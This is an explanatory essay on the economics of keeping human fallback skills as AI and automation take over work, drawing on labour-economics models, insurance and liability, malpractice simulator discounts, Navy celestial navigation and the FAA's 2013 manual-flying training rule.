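Workers in the second version of the model can choose between two identical firms. Both pay the same market wage for a given level of skill, so a worker chooses partly by personal taste and partly by how much skill each job would build. This means a firm can now attract workers by offering them more practice.

In the model, a firm competing for staff tends to give most practice to its best people below the AI's level. Involving someone in the work reduces output in proportion to the gap between their skill and the AI's. If the AI produces 0.9, the gap is 0.1 for a person at 0.8 and 0.6 for a person at 0.3, so six times as much output is lost by involving the weaker person. The model also assumes that wages rise faster at higher levels of skill, which makes a little extra skill worth more to people who already have a lot. However, their higher wages reduce what the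 firm gains by attracting them.

| | Workers cannot leave | Workers can leave |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets most practice | The least skilled | The most skilled below the AI's level |
| Effect of a more capable AI later | None | More practice |
| Effect of a more reliable AI later | Less practice | More or less, depending on how often it fails |

Capability means how good the AI's output is when it works, and reliability means how often it works. If workers cannot leave, a more capable AI in the second period doesn't change how much practice the firm offers, because the firm will need their skill only when the AI fails. If they can leave, a more capable AI gives them more to learn from, and the firm offers more practice because the same amount of practice now attracts more people.

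Reliability has mixed effects because people in the model learn best when the AI sometimes fails. In the paper's example, people practice most when the AI fails about half the time. Hardly anyone would deploy a system that unreliable, and below that failure rate each improvement in reliability reduces practice. So for the systems people use, greater reliability probably weakens this motive as well, while greater capability strengthens it.

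Workers' ability to leave can also reduce practice overall. If workers give little weight to skill when they choose a job, offering practice attracts few of them, and the firm still loses some of the workers it trains. Singh and colleagues prove that practice is then no higher than the level a firm would choose if its workers could not work elsewhere. This is close to Becker's result that firms don't pay for skills a rival can hire away.

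In another example, one of two identical firms involves its workers fully and the other doesn't involve them at all. The second firm earns more (7.73 per worker against 7.47) because it can hire people the first one trained. Some skill still survives because, unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, a firm whose rival stops involving its workers does best by involving its own fully. The AI in this example fails 72% of the time at first and 48% later, which makes a fallback unusually valuable.

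These results are theoretical, and most assume that firms cannot compete on pay, though a numerical check that allows bonuses gives similar answers. For fallback skill, the more important assumption is that other employers will pay for what a person can do unaided. They may pay very little for it if their automation nearly always works too. A young programmer might then reasonably prefer a firm that teaches her to manage AI agents over one that has her debug by hand.

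### Why employers pay for general training

Employers do pay for general training, despite Becker's result. *The Structure of Wages and Investment in General Training* (Acemoglu and Pischke, 1999) explains that they can profit from training that raises a worker's output by more than it raises her wage. It isn't enough that changing jobs costs workers money. Suppose leaving costs a worker $5,000 a year, so her employer can pay her $5,000 less than she produces. If a $10,000 course raises her output from $50,000 to $55,000, her wage rises from $45,000 to $50,000. The firm makes $5,000 a year from her before and after, so it has no reason to pay for the course.

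Now suppose the course raises her wage only to $47,000, because other employers can't easily tell how good she has become. The firm's margin rises from $5,000 to $8,000, and it recovers the cost of the course in a little over three years if she stays. Unions, minimum wages and the difficulty of finding a new job can have the same effect, because each can narrow the pay gap between skilled and unskilled people.

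The best evidence is from German apprenticeships, which teach largely general skills and end with an outside exam. *Beyond Becker* (Acemoglu and Pischke, 1999) uses a 1991 survey in which firms spent an average of DM 29,573 a year on each apprentice and got work worth DM 11,711 in return. Some of that spending was on trainers the firms would have employed anyway, and the work may have been worth more than the survey assumed. If part-time trainers are left out and the value of the work is doubled, firms with 500 or more employees still had a net cost of about DM 7,500 per apprentice, while firms with fewer than ten made a profit of more than DM 10,000.

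American temporary-work agencies also taught typing and computer skills free to people who had no obligation to work for them afterwards. Becker's theory still describes some jobs well, such as securities brokerage, where trainees worked for close to the minimum wage until they qualified.

An apprentice or a typist uses the new skill every day, whereas workers use a fallback skill only when automation fails. Suppose the course in the example taught a skill that mattered only during the 1% of working time when the AI was down. The extra output would be worth $50 a year instead of $5,000, and the firm would never recover the $10,000 unless a failure was very expensive or the skill also improved everyday work with AI.

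This argument is also in some tension with the one about workers choosing jobs that build skill. The more other employers can see a worker's manual skill and will pay for it, the more reason she has to seek out a job that teaches it, and the smaller the share of the return her employer keeps. Worker and employer can both have a motive to build the same skill, but both motives are unlikely to be strong.

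### Liability

A firm in the two-firm game gained 2 by dropping practice, so an expected accident cost of 3 was enough to deter it. In principle, courts can impose such a cost by making firms compensate the people they harm, without a rule about training.

Failures are rare, so liability deters a firm from dropping practice only if each failure is very expensive. If dropping practice causes one extra failure a century, the firm must lose 300 per failure for the expected cost to be 3 a year. That is thirty years of profit at 10 a year. A firm with assets of 100 can lose only 100, which cuts the expected cost to 1 a year and makes dropping practice worthwhile again. Liability therefore works best on firms with a lot to lose, or for failures that are frequent and small enough for a firm to survive.

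Insurance solves the problem of firms that can't pay for a loss, but it may remove their incentive to keep staff in practice. If an insurer covers the loss and charges the same premium whether or not staff practise, a firm saves money by dropping practice. The premium therefore has to depend on practice, and somebody has to check that staff are practising.

### Insurers that check

In *Insuring the Fallback*, Bauer (2026) models this for professional services such as radiology or translation. Clients can no longer judge a firm by its reports, because AI writes fluent reports for everyone. A firm whose people can still catch the AI's mistakes could show this by promising to pay damages for any they miss. The promise costs a skilled firm less than an unskilled one, so clients can infer something about a firm's skill from its willingness to make it.

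In Bauer's scenario the AI fails on 25% of jobs. The skilled firm catches about 84% of those failures and the unskilled firm 17%, and the client can prove 60% of the failures that get through. The skilled firm would then pay damages on 2.4% of jobs and the unskilled firm on 12.4%. If each promises €100,000 in damages, this costs the skilled firm about €2,400 a job and the unskilled firm €12,400. The €10,000 difference discourages the unskilled firm from making the same promise.

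Suppose both firms now promise €1 million and buy insurance that covers €900,000 of it. If the insurer doesn't check their practice, it charges them the same premium. Their expected costs then differ only on the €100,000 they still bear themselves, so the difference is €10,000 again. Although the promise is ten times larger, it discourages the unskilled firm no more than before. If the insurer audits both firms perfectly and charges each its expected losses, the difference is about €100,000.

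Bauer's general result is that the range of contracts over which a single promise can separate skilled from unskilled firms is proportional to

*W* + (1 + λ)*qK*

Here *W* is the firm's own capital, *K* is the insurer's capital, λ is the insurer's markup, and *q* is the probability that an audit reveals how skilled the firm is. Without an audit, *q* is zero and the insurer's capital drops out of the expression. Unaudited insurance can make promises usable for larger contracts, but it doesn't widen the range that each promise covers. With the scenario's values, the expression equals 1.20 without audits, 2.21 when audits succeed 45% of the time, and 3.45 when they always succeed.

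In this model, an insurer acting alone would never audit. Audits cost money, and if the insurer charges everyone in a profession the same price, audits also reveal that it has been overcharging the skilled firms. Insurance also lowers a firm's return on staying skilled, because the insurer covers losses that skill would have prevented. Audits remove the part of this problem that comes from uniform pricing, but not the part that comes from the insurer's markup.

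The paper is a preprint by a single author at a consultancy, and it builds on four of his own companion papers. Bauer states that none of the scenario values is an estimate. No study has measured how many AI errors people catch at different levels of practice, so Bauer has to assume it. Separation is only one possible outcome, and the same market can also settle into a state in which nobody makes the promise. Even without the rest of the model, though, an insurer that charges everybody the same premium gives nobody a reason to practise.

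Bauer also reports that exclusions for generative AI began to appear in general liability policies in January 2026. A firm with such an exclusion has to pay for the excluded losses itself, which gives it more reason to keep its people skilled, at least if it could afford a failure.

### A malpractice insurer that pays for practice

CRICO, the malpractice insurer owned by the Harvard medical community, has offered lower premiums since 2001 to doctors who train in simulators. Cooper describes the current programme as an insider in *Insurance-driven Simulation-Based Perioperative Team Simulation Training to Improve Patient Care*. Surgical teams rehearse emergencies for at least half a day every three years, with a one-hour refresher in each year between. About 75% of the doctors CRICO insures take part. Their departments receive an average discount of about 15%, rising to 63% for anaesthesiologists.

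The scheme began when CRICO offered the heads of anaesthesia a discount because claims against their doctors were falling. The heads asked that it instead reward senior doctors who did the simulator training already required of trainees. According to CRICO/RMF, the insurer and its risk-management foundation, a 10% discount worth about $500 was enough to get every anaesthesiologist to take part. But McCarthy and Cooper (2007) write in *Malpractice Insurance Carrier Provides Premium Incentive for Simulation-Based Training* that the discount had tripled to 19%, which implies that it started at about 6%. Either way, the discount started small, so the doctors may have wanted the training anyway.

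Schaffer, Babayan and colleagues compared malpractice claims before and after simulation training for 292 obstetrician-gynecologists who attended at least one session between 2002 and 2019 (*Association of Simulation Training With Rates of Medical Malpractice Claims Among Obstetrician-Gynecologists*, 2021).

| Period compared | Claims per 100 doctor-years before | After | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|
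| Whole study | 11.2 | 5.7 | under 0.001 |
| Two years either side | 9.2 | 5.4 | 0.043 |
| One year either side | 8.8 | 5.3 | 0.162 |

Claims fell by about half over the whole study, though the one-year comparison is too imprecise to rule out chance. The average payment and the severity of injuries did not change significantly. Doctors who attended training once had 6.3 claims per 100 years afterward, compared with 2.1 for those who attended twice and 1.3 for three or more times.

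That looks like a strong effect of repeated practice, but Healio (2021) reports that only 19.9% of the doctors, or about 58 people, attended three or more sessions. Doctors who keep coming back may be more careful to begin with. The study's abstract describes no comparison group of untrained doctors, so other changes over those 17 years may explain some or all of the drop in claims. The lead author was affiliated with both the insurer and the simulation centre. Cooper treats the discounts themselves as evidence that the training works, since CRICO's actuaries base them on expected claims. This is reasonable, because the insurer loses money if the actuaries are wrong.

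The evidence from other maternity wards is mixed. *Practical obstetric multi-professional training (PROMPT)* (Papageorgiou, Brodowski and colleagues, 2025) reviews a programme of emergency drills that began in Bristol in 2000. The Bristol hospital spent about €149,000 a year on the programme, 89% of it on releasing staff from their normal work. The review estimates the savings from fewer injured babies at €32.5 million a year, more than 200 times the cost. In Victoria, Australia, where a state insurer supported the drills, the estimated reduction in litigation costs was more than 20 times the programme's cost.

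Randomised trials are much less encouraging. The same review describes a Cochrane review of 11 trials, which found with low certainty that interactive emergency training may make little or no difference to patients' survival. In a trial of PROMPT in 12 Scottish maternity units, the share of babies in poor condition five minutes after birth rose from 1.32% to 1.59%. Papageorgiou and colleagues, some of whom use PROMPT at their own hospital, think the drills work if staff repeat them every year with the original materials. An insurer deciding whether to offer a discount would have to weigh these weak results against the impressive savings reported in uncontrolled studies.

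CRICO shows that an insurer will pay for people to rehearse rare emergencies, but its sessions mainly teach teamwork, not how to work after a machine has stopped. Its ownership is also unusual, because its owners employ many of the doctors it insures and so keep more of the benefit of training than a commercial insurer would. If a commercial insurer pays to train a doctor who then switches to a competitor, the competitor gets the benefit of fewer claims, much as a rival employer benefits from general training. In Bauer's model, too, auditing is worthwhile when insurer and insured share the gains, but not for the insurer alone.

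### Repeated dealing

Rivals that meet year after year can punish each other. Suppose each firm in the two-firm game keeps up practice as long as the other does, and drops it for good once it finds that the other has stopped. Let *d* be the value a firm puts on a unit of next year's profit compared with a unit of this year's. A firm that keeps practising earns 10 every year, which is worth

10 + 10*d* + 10*d*² + … = 10/(1 − *d*)

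If it drops practice, it earns 12 this year and 8 in every later year, which is worth

12 + 8*d*/(1 − *d*)

Multiplying both by (1 − *d*) shows that keeping up practice is at least as good when 10 ≥ 12 − 4*d*, or *d* ≥ 0.5, which means the firm values next year's profit at least half as much as this year's. Most firms are more patient than that, so on these numbers two rivals could keep up practice without a regulator.

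This assumes that the rival notices within a year. If it takes four years, the firm that drops practice earns 12 in each of them before its profit falls to 8. Its total is then worth

12(1 − *d*⁴)/(1 − *d*) + 8*d*⁴/(1 − *d*)

Keeping practice is now at least as good only when 10 ≥ 12 − 4*d*⁴. That means *d*⁴ must be at least 0.5, so *d* must be at least 0.84. With a delay of *n* years, the condition is *dⁿ* ≥ 0.5.

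| Years before the rival notices | Lowest *d* that keeps practice going | Highest yearly discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 100% |
| 4 | 0.84 | 19% |
| 10 | 0.93 | 7% |
| 20 | 0.97 | 3.5% |

The manager in Catrinescu's model, who discounts at 33% a year, would keep practising only if the rival noticed a cut within about two and a half years. The risk of going out of business makes a firm discount future profit more heavily. A firm that values next year's profit at 0.88 of this year's, but has a 5% chance of closing each year, has an effective *d* of just under 0.84 and would drop practice if the rival took four years to notice.

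Skill decay is hard to detect. An airline can see a rival's price cut the same day, but it can't see the rival's pilots getting worse at flying by hand, and the rival itself may not know. Accidents are poor evidence because careful firms sometimes have them, while a careless firm can go decades without one. If firms retaliate after every accident, they will sometimes punish a rival that did nothing wrong and end their mutual restraint by mistake. If they hold off until there is a clear pattern, they may wait ten or twenty years. Industries can shorten that delay by letting competitors inspect one another's operations, as nuclear operators do with their plants.

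Retaliation is also hard to target and slow to reverse. In an industry of ten airlines, nine would have to let their own pilots' skills fade to punish the tenth, and their passengers would bear much of the risk. If the tenth then resumed training, the others would need years to recover the lost skills. An airline that expects its rivals to see this may doubt that they would retaliate.

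## The case that much of the skill should be let go

An airline that lets its pilots' manual skills fade is making a mistake only if those skills were worth maintaining. Most of the argument about competition depends on the assumption that they were. Some people doubt this because they think that the automation is often safer than the person who would take over, that practising on real work causes accidents, and that staff could spend the training hours on tasks they do every week.

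This view doesn't require perfect automation, because a person taking over may not be the best fallback. Singh and colleagues describe Waymo's driverless cars as crashing at rates below human benchmarks. When the road ahead is ambiguous, the cars contact a remote specialist for guidance, so nobody has to keep a driver in practice for each car.

### When adding a person makes the result worse

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the meta-analysis that Singh and colleagues cite, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. It measured differences in Hedges' *g*, roughly the gap between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. People with AI beat people alone by 0.64, but fell 0.23 short of whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) splits the results and shows that they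 depended heavily on which was stronger. When the person was better, the pair beat the person alone by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the pair did 0.54 worse than the AI alone.

Those experiments mostly used older AI that did not generate text or images. Newer systems apparently haven't solved the problem, although *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall effect in either direction in the studies from 2022 and 2023. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise for generative AI, with 1,955 results from 420 papers and almost no overlap with the earlier set. People with AI again beat people alone, by 0.53, and again fell short of the better of people alone or AI alone, by 0.35. The confidence intervals for the old and new shortfalls overlap, so these results don't show that the problem has got worse.

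Only 171 of the new results come from experiments that also tested the AI alone, and the effects vary widely between experiments. AI agents searched for the studies and extracted the data, with small human checks. The benchmark is hard to beat because it is the score of either the human or the AI alone, whichever did better in the experiment, and an employer has to guess in advance which that will be.

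People make good AI output worse partly by trusting AI at the wrong times. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites a study in which radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45% when they were given wrong suggestions supposedly from an AI. Singh and colleagues cite another radiology study in which doctors gave the AI's predictions too little weight. Even a person with good judgment may add little if they make the same mistakes as the AI. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) derives how human and AI errors must be related for combining them to help, and finds that current models do not naturally meet those conditions in forecasting tests.

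As the AI improves, a human reviewer has fewer errors to fix but about as many correct answers to spoil. Suppose a reviewer corrects 80% of the AI's errors but also wrongly overrules 1% of its correct answers. If the AI errs in 50 cases out of 1,000, the reviewer fixes 40 and spoils about 10. If it errs in one case out of 1,000, the reviewer fixes 0.8 on average and still spoils about 10. This reviewer does more harm than good once the AI's error rate drops below about 1.2%.

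But a person who takes over when automation fails often doesn't have to judge whether the machine is wrong, as a reviewer does. When an autopilot disconnects, the pilot has no correct answer from it to overrule by mistake. The experiments studied people working beside a running AI, so they count against maintaining skill by giving people live work that the AI does better. They provide very little evidence about simulator practice. Vaccaro and colleagues also note that their estimates do not show how working with AI affects skill retention, and retaining skill is the reason an employer would accept worse output today.

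### Accidents during practice

A helicopter pilot whose engine fails can still land by autorotation, in which air flowing up through the rotor keeps it turning during the descent. Robinson Helicopter's *Practice Autorotations Cause Many Training Accidents* (2003), a manufacturer's safety notice revised in 2019, calls practice autorotations the leading cause of helicopter training accidents. This is a good argument for simulators, where a pilot can perform dozens of emergency manoeuvres in two hours, according to Aviation Week's *Conditions That Cause Autorotation Mishaps, Part 3*.

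In 1949, American regulators dropped spin recovery from the requirements for a private pilot's licence, largely because practising it was killing pilots. Until then, applicants had to put the aircraft into a two-turn spin in each direction and recover to within 10 degrees of a chosen heading. An FAA official quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *The Spin Debate* says that 48% of fatal accidents in that era involved a stall or spin, and that most of those were training-related. *To spin or not to spin*, from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, reports that deliberate practice spins were killing more pilots than accidental ones.

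The regulator stopped testing pilots other than instructors on spins and put more weight on recognising the stall that comes before a spin. Spin accidents then declined. It is unclear how much of the decline came from dropping the practice and how much from better teaching about stalls. Some pilots have probably died because they lacked the skill. Smithsonian Magazine quotes one accident finding that lists the pilot's lack of training in spin recovery as a contributing factor. Overall, the change seems to have prevented more harm than it caused.

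No machine had taken over spin recovery, so the parallel with automation is only partial. But the example shows that people can be safer without a skill that would save them in an emergency, if they learn to avoid the emergency instead. Dropping the skill may also be hard to reverse. Landsberg, in *Safety Pilot*, opposes bringing the test back partly because flying schools no longer have the capacity to teach spins to everyone.

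### The break-even test

Practice pays if

(*p*₀ − *p*₁) × *L* > *C*

where *p*₀ is the yearly chance of a disaster without practice, *p*₁ is the chance with it, *L* is the loss if the disaster happens, and *C* is the yearly bill. If practice causes accidents of its own, those count towards *p*₁.

If a disaster causes a loss of $500 million, four extra simulator hours must cut the yearly chance of one by at least 0.36 percentage points to be worth their $1.8 million bill. For an airline that carries 10 million passengers a year, 100 to a flight, that means preventing one disaster in every 28 million flights. If the yearly chance of this kind of disaster is already 0.2%, less than the required cut, even training that eliminated the risk would not be worth $1.8 million.

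It is almost impossible for one airline to apply this test from its own experience. Suppose practice lowers the yearly chance of a disaster from 1% to 0.64%, just enough to break even. Over 50 years the airline would expect 0.5 disasters without practice and 0.32 with it, so it would most likely see none either way.

The answer also depends on whose losses count. Suppose a crash costs $2 billion in total, of which the airline bears $500 million. For society, the $1.8 million training breaks even if it cuts the yearly chance of a crash by 0.09 percentage points. If the true cut is 0.2 points, the training is well worth having for society but unprofitable for the airline. It costs more than it saves, even counting everyone's losses, if the true cut is only 0.01 points.

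Calling a skill obsolete is a stronger claim than either of these. It means that people would gain next to nothing from the skill even if practice were free, because something else now does the job as well or better in every situation that matters. Arithmetic with a slide rule is a fair example. A firm's decision to stop paying for a skill shows only that the firm expected to get back less than it spent. It doesn't prove that the skill is obsolete, though people who want to let the skill go sometimes cite it as proof.

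### When one fault stops everyone

Satellite navigation is an example of many operators depending on one system. A British government study found that a 1.5-watt transmitter can block GPS for 30 kilometres, according to Naval Technology. In a 2008 trial, a ship could not navigate and had to stop, even though its crew knew exactly when and where the jamming would happen. In October 2026 the UK government advised the maritime sector to plan for such disruption and practise alternatives, according to Yachting Monthly's *MCA tells maritime sector to plan for life without GPS* (2026).

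Suppose ten operators depend on the same system, and each faces the $1.8 million bill and the $500 million loss. If one fault hits all ten and the losses simply add up, the joint bill is $18 million and the joint loss is $5 billion, so the break-even cut is still 0.36 points.

The answer changes if a joint failure costs more than ten separate ones. When a single operator stops, its customers can turn to the other nine, but when all ten stop they have nowhere to go. If that raises the total loss to $20 billion, the break-even cut falls to 0.09 points. Each operator still counts only its own $500 million, though, so all ten might drop the practice when it would be worth keeping. (One that could still work while its rivals were at a standstill might charge a great deal for it, which gives it some private reason to prepare.)

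Not all ten need the skill. Suppose two keep it, for $3.6 million a year, and can handle the most urgent fifth of the work. If that fifth accounts for half of the $20 billion, the break-even cut is under 0.04 points. This is much better value than having all ten practice, and the other eight can let the skill go, provided somebody arranges for the two to be paid.

### When a lost skill takes years to rebuild

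Dropping a skill that is useless today works badly if circumstances change and relearning is slow. Being able to respond later has option value, which can justify paying for practice that currently prevents nothing.

Suppose a danger doesn't exist yet but has a chance *h* of appearing each year. Once it appears, skilled staff would prevent expected losses of *B* a year, and a firm that has dropped the skill needs *R* years to rebuild it. Ignoring the cost of the rebuilding, keeping the skill pays if

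*h* × *R* × *B* > *C*

Let *C* be $1.8 million again, and let *B* be $25 million, the expected yearly value of cutting the annual chance of a $500 million loss by 5 percentage points.

| Years to rebuild the skill | Keeping it pays if the yearly chance of the danger appearing exceeds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7.2% |
| 5 | 1.4% |
| 10 | 0.7% |

A firm that sees the danger coming three years ahead can start rebuilding three years earlier. Keeping a small core of experts can also shorten the rebuilding. If the danger has a 0.5% chance of appearing each year, keeping everyone in practice costs more than it saves, even when rebuilding takes ten years. But if the firm could halve that time by spending $90,000 a year on a few instructors, it would reduce its expected losses by $625,000 a year.

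### Celestial navigation in the US Navy

Navigators at sea used to find their position by celestial navigation, measuring the height of the sun, moon and stars with a sextant. A skilled navigator can get within about 1.5 miles, while GPS is accurate to within feet. In the 1990s a review board at the US Naval Academy concluded that celestial navigation "is seldom used in the fleet". An associate dean compared it to the slide rule, according to Ocean Navigator.

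Accounts of when the teaching stopped differ because it stopped in stages. Military Times' *Naval Academy reinstates celestial navigation* (2015) says the Academy cut its full course in 1998. Ocean Navigator's *Despite buzz. Navy will still teach stars* reported at the time that the Academy meant to replace the hand calculations with software but keep teaching the sextant. The remaining lessons were later dropped too. *Charting a New Course* (Arneson, 2015), the Navy's announcement of the subject's return, dates its removal from the Academy to 2006, the same year that training in the fleet ended.

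The Navy wanted the time to teach young officers a complex electronic charting system. The admiral in charge of training explains in Michigan Public's *U.S. Navy Brings Back Navigation By The Stars For Officers* (2016) that "we don't have infinite training time available". The Navy brought celestial navigation back for ships' navigators in 2011 and at the Academy in 2015, mainly because it had become worried about jamming and hacking. Arneson adds that ordinary electrical and satellite faults are more likely to cause failures than cyber attacks.

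Dropping celestial navigation did the Navy little visible harm. GPS kept working during the gap. Michigan Public mentions at least one Navy ship that ran aground partly because of problems with its electronic navigation, but a celestial position accurate to 1.5 miles is not much help near rocks. The Navy gained years of training time and restored the subject before it had to fight a war without GPS. It was also lucky, because an enemy that knows a fleet cannot navigate without GPS has more reason to attack GPS.

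The US Merchant Marine Academy also helped the Navy rebuild the skill. It had never stopped teaching celestial navigation, and one of its instructors shared materials with the Naval Academy. The Merchant Marine Academy served as the small core of experts, although the Navy had not paid it to do so. A foundation of old navigators, set up in the 1980s to stay in touch with people who could teach the subject, had disbanded in 2002 because its members were dying.

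Putting celestial navigation back on the curriculum did not restore the skill. Midshipmen got three hours of theory. Since 2015 the Navy has also required every ship to complete a day's work in celestial navigation every day. But when an instructor asked more than 1,000 students on the navigator courses whether they had ever done one, fewer than half said yes. Most admitted that it was the first thing they dropped when administrative work piled up (O'Donnell and Chlaupek, 2025, *Ships must practice celestial navigation*).

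They also describe what proficiency takes. In 2022 the two navigated the USS *Essex* 1,800 nautical miles from Hawaii to California without electronics, after the crew had practised on two earlier ocean crossings. Both navigators spent about 18 hours a day on or near the bridge, and the hand calculations took three to four hours a day. The ship was five miles off track on the first day and stayed within two miles after that. Other sailors secretly followed its position on GPS, with orders to step in if it strayed ten miles, which made live practice reasonably safe.

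These accounts give the time spent keeping up the skill but not the cost in dollars, and the Navy is now spending more time on it. The Navy lengthened its navigator course from five weeks in 2025 to seven, though the course also covers electronic systems, according to the U.S. Department of War's *Graduates of Navy's Surface Navigation Course Steer Fleet* (2026). Every ship crossing open ocean must now practise celestial navigation. Instructors say that students who learn the old methods first are quicker to notice when the electronic display looks wrong, a daily benefit that the break-even test leaves out.

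The comparison with the slide rule was therefore wrong about the sextant but nearly right about the arithmetic. O'Donnell and Chlaupek suggest that navigators attempting a similar voyage use the Navy's celestial software to avoid the hand calculations. The software needs electricity but not GPS, so a ship needs someone who can do the sums on paper only if it has lost its computers as well as GPS.

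## Airlines: training, margins and manual flying

Airlines seldom publish what they spend on keeping pilots able to fly by hand, and an airline that cut manual flying practice to save money would have little reason to announce it, so direct evidence of such cuts is scarce. There is better evidence about related choices: which manoeuvres airlines left out of training until a rule required them, what they tell pilots about using the autopilot, and how Boeing sold an aircraft partly by saving its customers money on training.

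### The Colgan Air crash and the 2013 rule

On 12 February 2009, a Colgan Air turboprop slowed too much on its approach to Buffalo, New York. The control column began to shake, a warning that the wings were about to stall and lose much of their lift. The captain should have pushed the column forward to lower the nose, but he pulled it back. The aircraft stalled and crashed into a house, killing everyone aboard and one person on the ground. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) blamed the captain's response and found that neither pilot had been monitoring the airspeed properly.

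The FAA thinks the manual flying training it now requires would probably have prevented the Colgan crash or made it less severe. The rules at the time did not require that training, and the FAA does not accuse Colgan of cutting it to save money.

A month before the crash, the FAA had proposed a complete overhaul of airline training, based on the work of a committee it set up in 2004. In 2010 Congress ordered it to require training in stalls and upsets, in which an aircraft tips or turns far outside its normal range. The FAA issued the final rule in November 2013. Pilots must now practise the following in a full flight simulator, both when they qualify and in recurrent training:

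- recovering from an upset
- recovering from a full stall, and from the automatic push on the control column that some aircraft use to prevent one
- flying slowly by hand
- flying by hand without reliable airspeed readings
- flying instrument departures and arrivals by hand
- recovering from a bounced landing

Unreliable airspeed was the fault that caught out the crew of Air France 447, four years before the rule.

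Airlines had until March 2019, ten years after the Colgan crash, to comply. The deadline was that late partly because many simulators could not accurately reproduce a full stall or a gusting crosswind, and according to FAA's *Air Carrier Training*, the regulator did not issue the standards for upgrading them until March 2016. Training on a misleading simulator can be worse than no training. In 2001, an American Airlines jet crashed in New York, killing 265 people, after the copilot responded to another aircraft's wake with violent rudder movements that tore off the tail fin. The NTSB found that a simulator exercise in the airline's upset training could have taught him to overreact.

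The FAA let airlines use one provision as soon as the rule took effect in 2014, because it saved them money. Under this provision, airlines that fly several similar types of aircraft could ask to reduce some of the training for moving between them.

The FAA left most of the original overhaul out of the rule. It dropped the reorganisation of all crew training and the new requirements for flight attendants and for dispatchers, who plan and follow flights from the ground. Leadership and mentoring for pilots went into a separate rule, which the FAA proposed in 2016 and made final in 2020. Only two of the 44 comments on that proposal opposed it, according to the FAA's *Pilot Professional Development* (2020), so resistance from airlines probably doesn't explain the delay.

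Airline resistance may have mattered more in 2013. Airlines had complained that the larger package was too prescriptive and that the FAA had underestimated its cost, and several of the provisions they singled out were among those the FAA dropped. The FAA said that finishing the whole package would have delayed the most urgent training, and that it wanted to see the combined effect of several other reforms first. Both explanations could be true, and the published rule doesn't show how much the complaints influenced the decision.

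### What the rule costs

The FAA timed two of its own pilots flying the new manoeuvres in an Airbus A330 simulator. It used timings from an earlier trial for the stall exercises that these pilots did not fly. The rental cost in this table uses the FAA's assumed price of $500 an hour.

| Type of training | Extra simulator time | Simulator rental |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | 90–135 minutes | $750–1,125 |
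| Moving to another aircraft type | 60–90 minutes | $500–750 |
| Promotion to captain | 45–60 minutes | $375–500 |
| Recurrent | 30–45 minutes | $250–375 |

The addition to recurrent training is much smaller than the four hours a year in the worked example of a 1,000-pilot airline. World Airline News reported that the FAA estimated the industry's costs at $274.1 million to $353.7 million, and the benefits at $689.2 million, over the ten years from 2019 to 2028. The midpoint of the cost range is about $31 million a year, shared among the 83 airlines that the FAA counted.

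Simulator rental is less than a third of this, so lower rental rates would not make the training much cheaper. The FAA calculated that the total would be $323.1 million if simulators cost $550 an hour and $332.4 million if they cost $600. The extra $50 an hour adds $9.3 million, which implies about 186,000 hours of simulator time over the decade. At $500 an hour, those hours cost $93 million, or about 30% of the midpoint. The rest is mainly people's time, including pilots' wages, instructors and ground school.

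The cost is small for most airlines, but the FAA estimated that two of the 22 airlines it examined with fewer than 1,500 employees would pay more than 1% of their annual revenue. At the 2% net margin that IATA forecasts for the industry in 2026, a cost of 1% of revenue would equal half an airline's profit. The FAA considered exempting small airlines or giving them seven years to comply, but refused because it wants the same level of safety at every airline. Some of the accidents that the rule was meant to prevent had also happened at small airlines.

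The benefit is much less certain than the cost. The FAA identified 11 accidents between 1988 and 2009 that the training might have prevented or made less severe. Together they killed 601 people. The agency scored how effective the training would have been in each case and assumed that similar accidents would otherwise continue. On those assumptions, the rule would still cover its highest estimated cost even if the benefit were overstated by nearly half.

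However, two crashes account for about two-thirds of the deaths, and neither is a clear example of missing manual skill. In the American Airlines crash of 2001, the airline's own training may have contributed to the copilot's mistake. In the other, a USAir Boeing 737 crashed near Pittsburgh in 1994, killing all 132 people aboard, after its rudder probably moved opposite to the pilots' command. If the benefit were spread in proportion to deaths, removing these two crashes would leave about $234 million, less than the lowest cost estimate. The real effect could be larger or smaller, because the FAA scored each accident separately. Other accidents on the list were failures of monitoring or runway procedure, so the $689.2 million is not an estimate of the value of manual flying skill.

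### What the airlines objected to

Airlines and their trade association disputed the estimates, saying that the FAA had ignored two decades of improvements in cockpit warning systems and procedures that had already made accidents rarer. Southwest reviewed the 28 NTSB recommendations cited in the earlier proposal and thought that at most four of the accidents behind them involved what pilots did in flight. It said the NTSB had not named inadequate training as the probable cause of any of the four. The FAA replied that it had used the recommendations to set the training requirements, and that they were only one of the things it considered when judging whether the training would have helped in each accident.

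Several airlines wanted the FAA to count only the last ten years of accidents, because flying had become much safer. When the FAA tried this, the estimated benefit rose by about 17%. This is probably because the American Airlines and Colgan crashes both fell within those ten years, so the same deaths were averaged over a shorter period.

The airlines had a better point about simulator bookings. They said the industry buys simulator time in four-hour blocks, whereas the FAA's cost estimate counted only the minutes used. If a 45-minute exercise does not fit into an existing session, the airline may have to pay $2,000 for a new block instead of $375 for the minutes used. The FAA answered that airlines had five years to renegotiate their contracts with simulator companies and unions. It also left out hotels and travel because it expected airlines to fit the exercises into existing training days.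 However, it calculated that the benefits would exceed the costs even with an extra day of travel.

The best evidence of what airlines did without a rule comes from a dispute over the FAA's earlier proposal. Many large airlines design their own training under the Advanced Qualification Program, an alternative to the standard syllabus, and the FAA approves each programme individually. The FAA had assumed that the proposal would cost these airlines very little. They objected, and when the FAA reviewed their programmes, it found that most of the new manoeuvres were missing, even though the airlines were free to include them and had plenty to lose from a crash.

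This counts against the view that self-interest leads airlines to maintain enough skill, but it doesn't show that competition was the cause. The airlines may have believed that the manoeuvres were not worth the time, and they could not teach some of them properly on the simulators then available. The FAA also noted that some airlines had already adopted parts of the new training.

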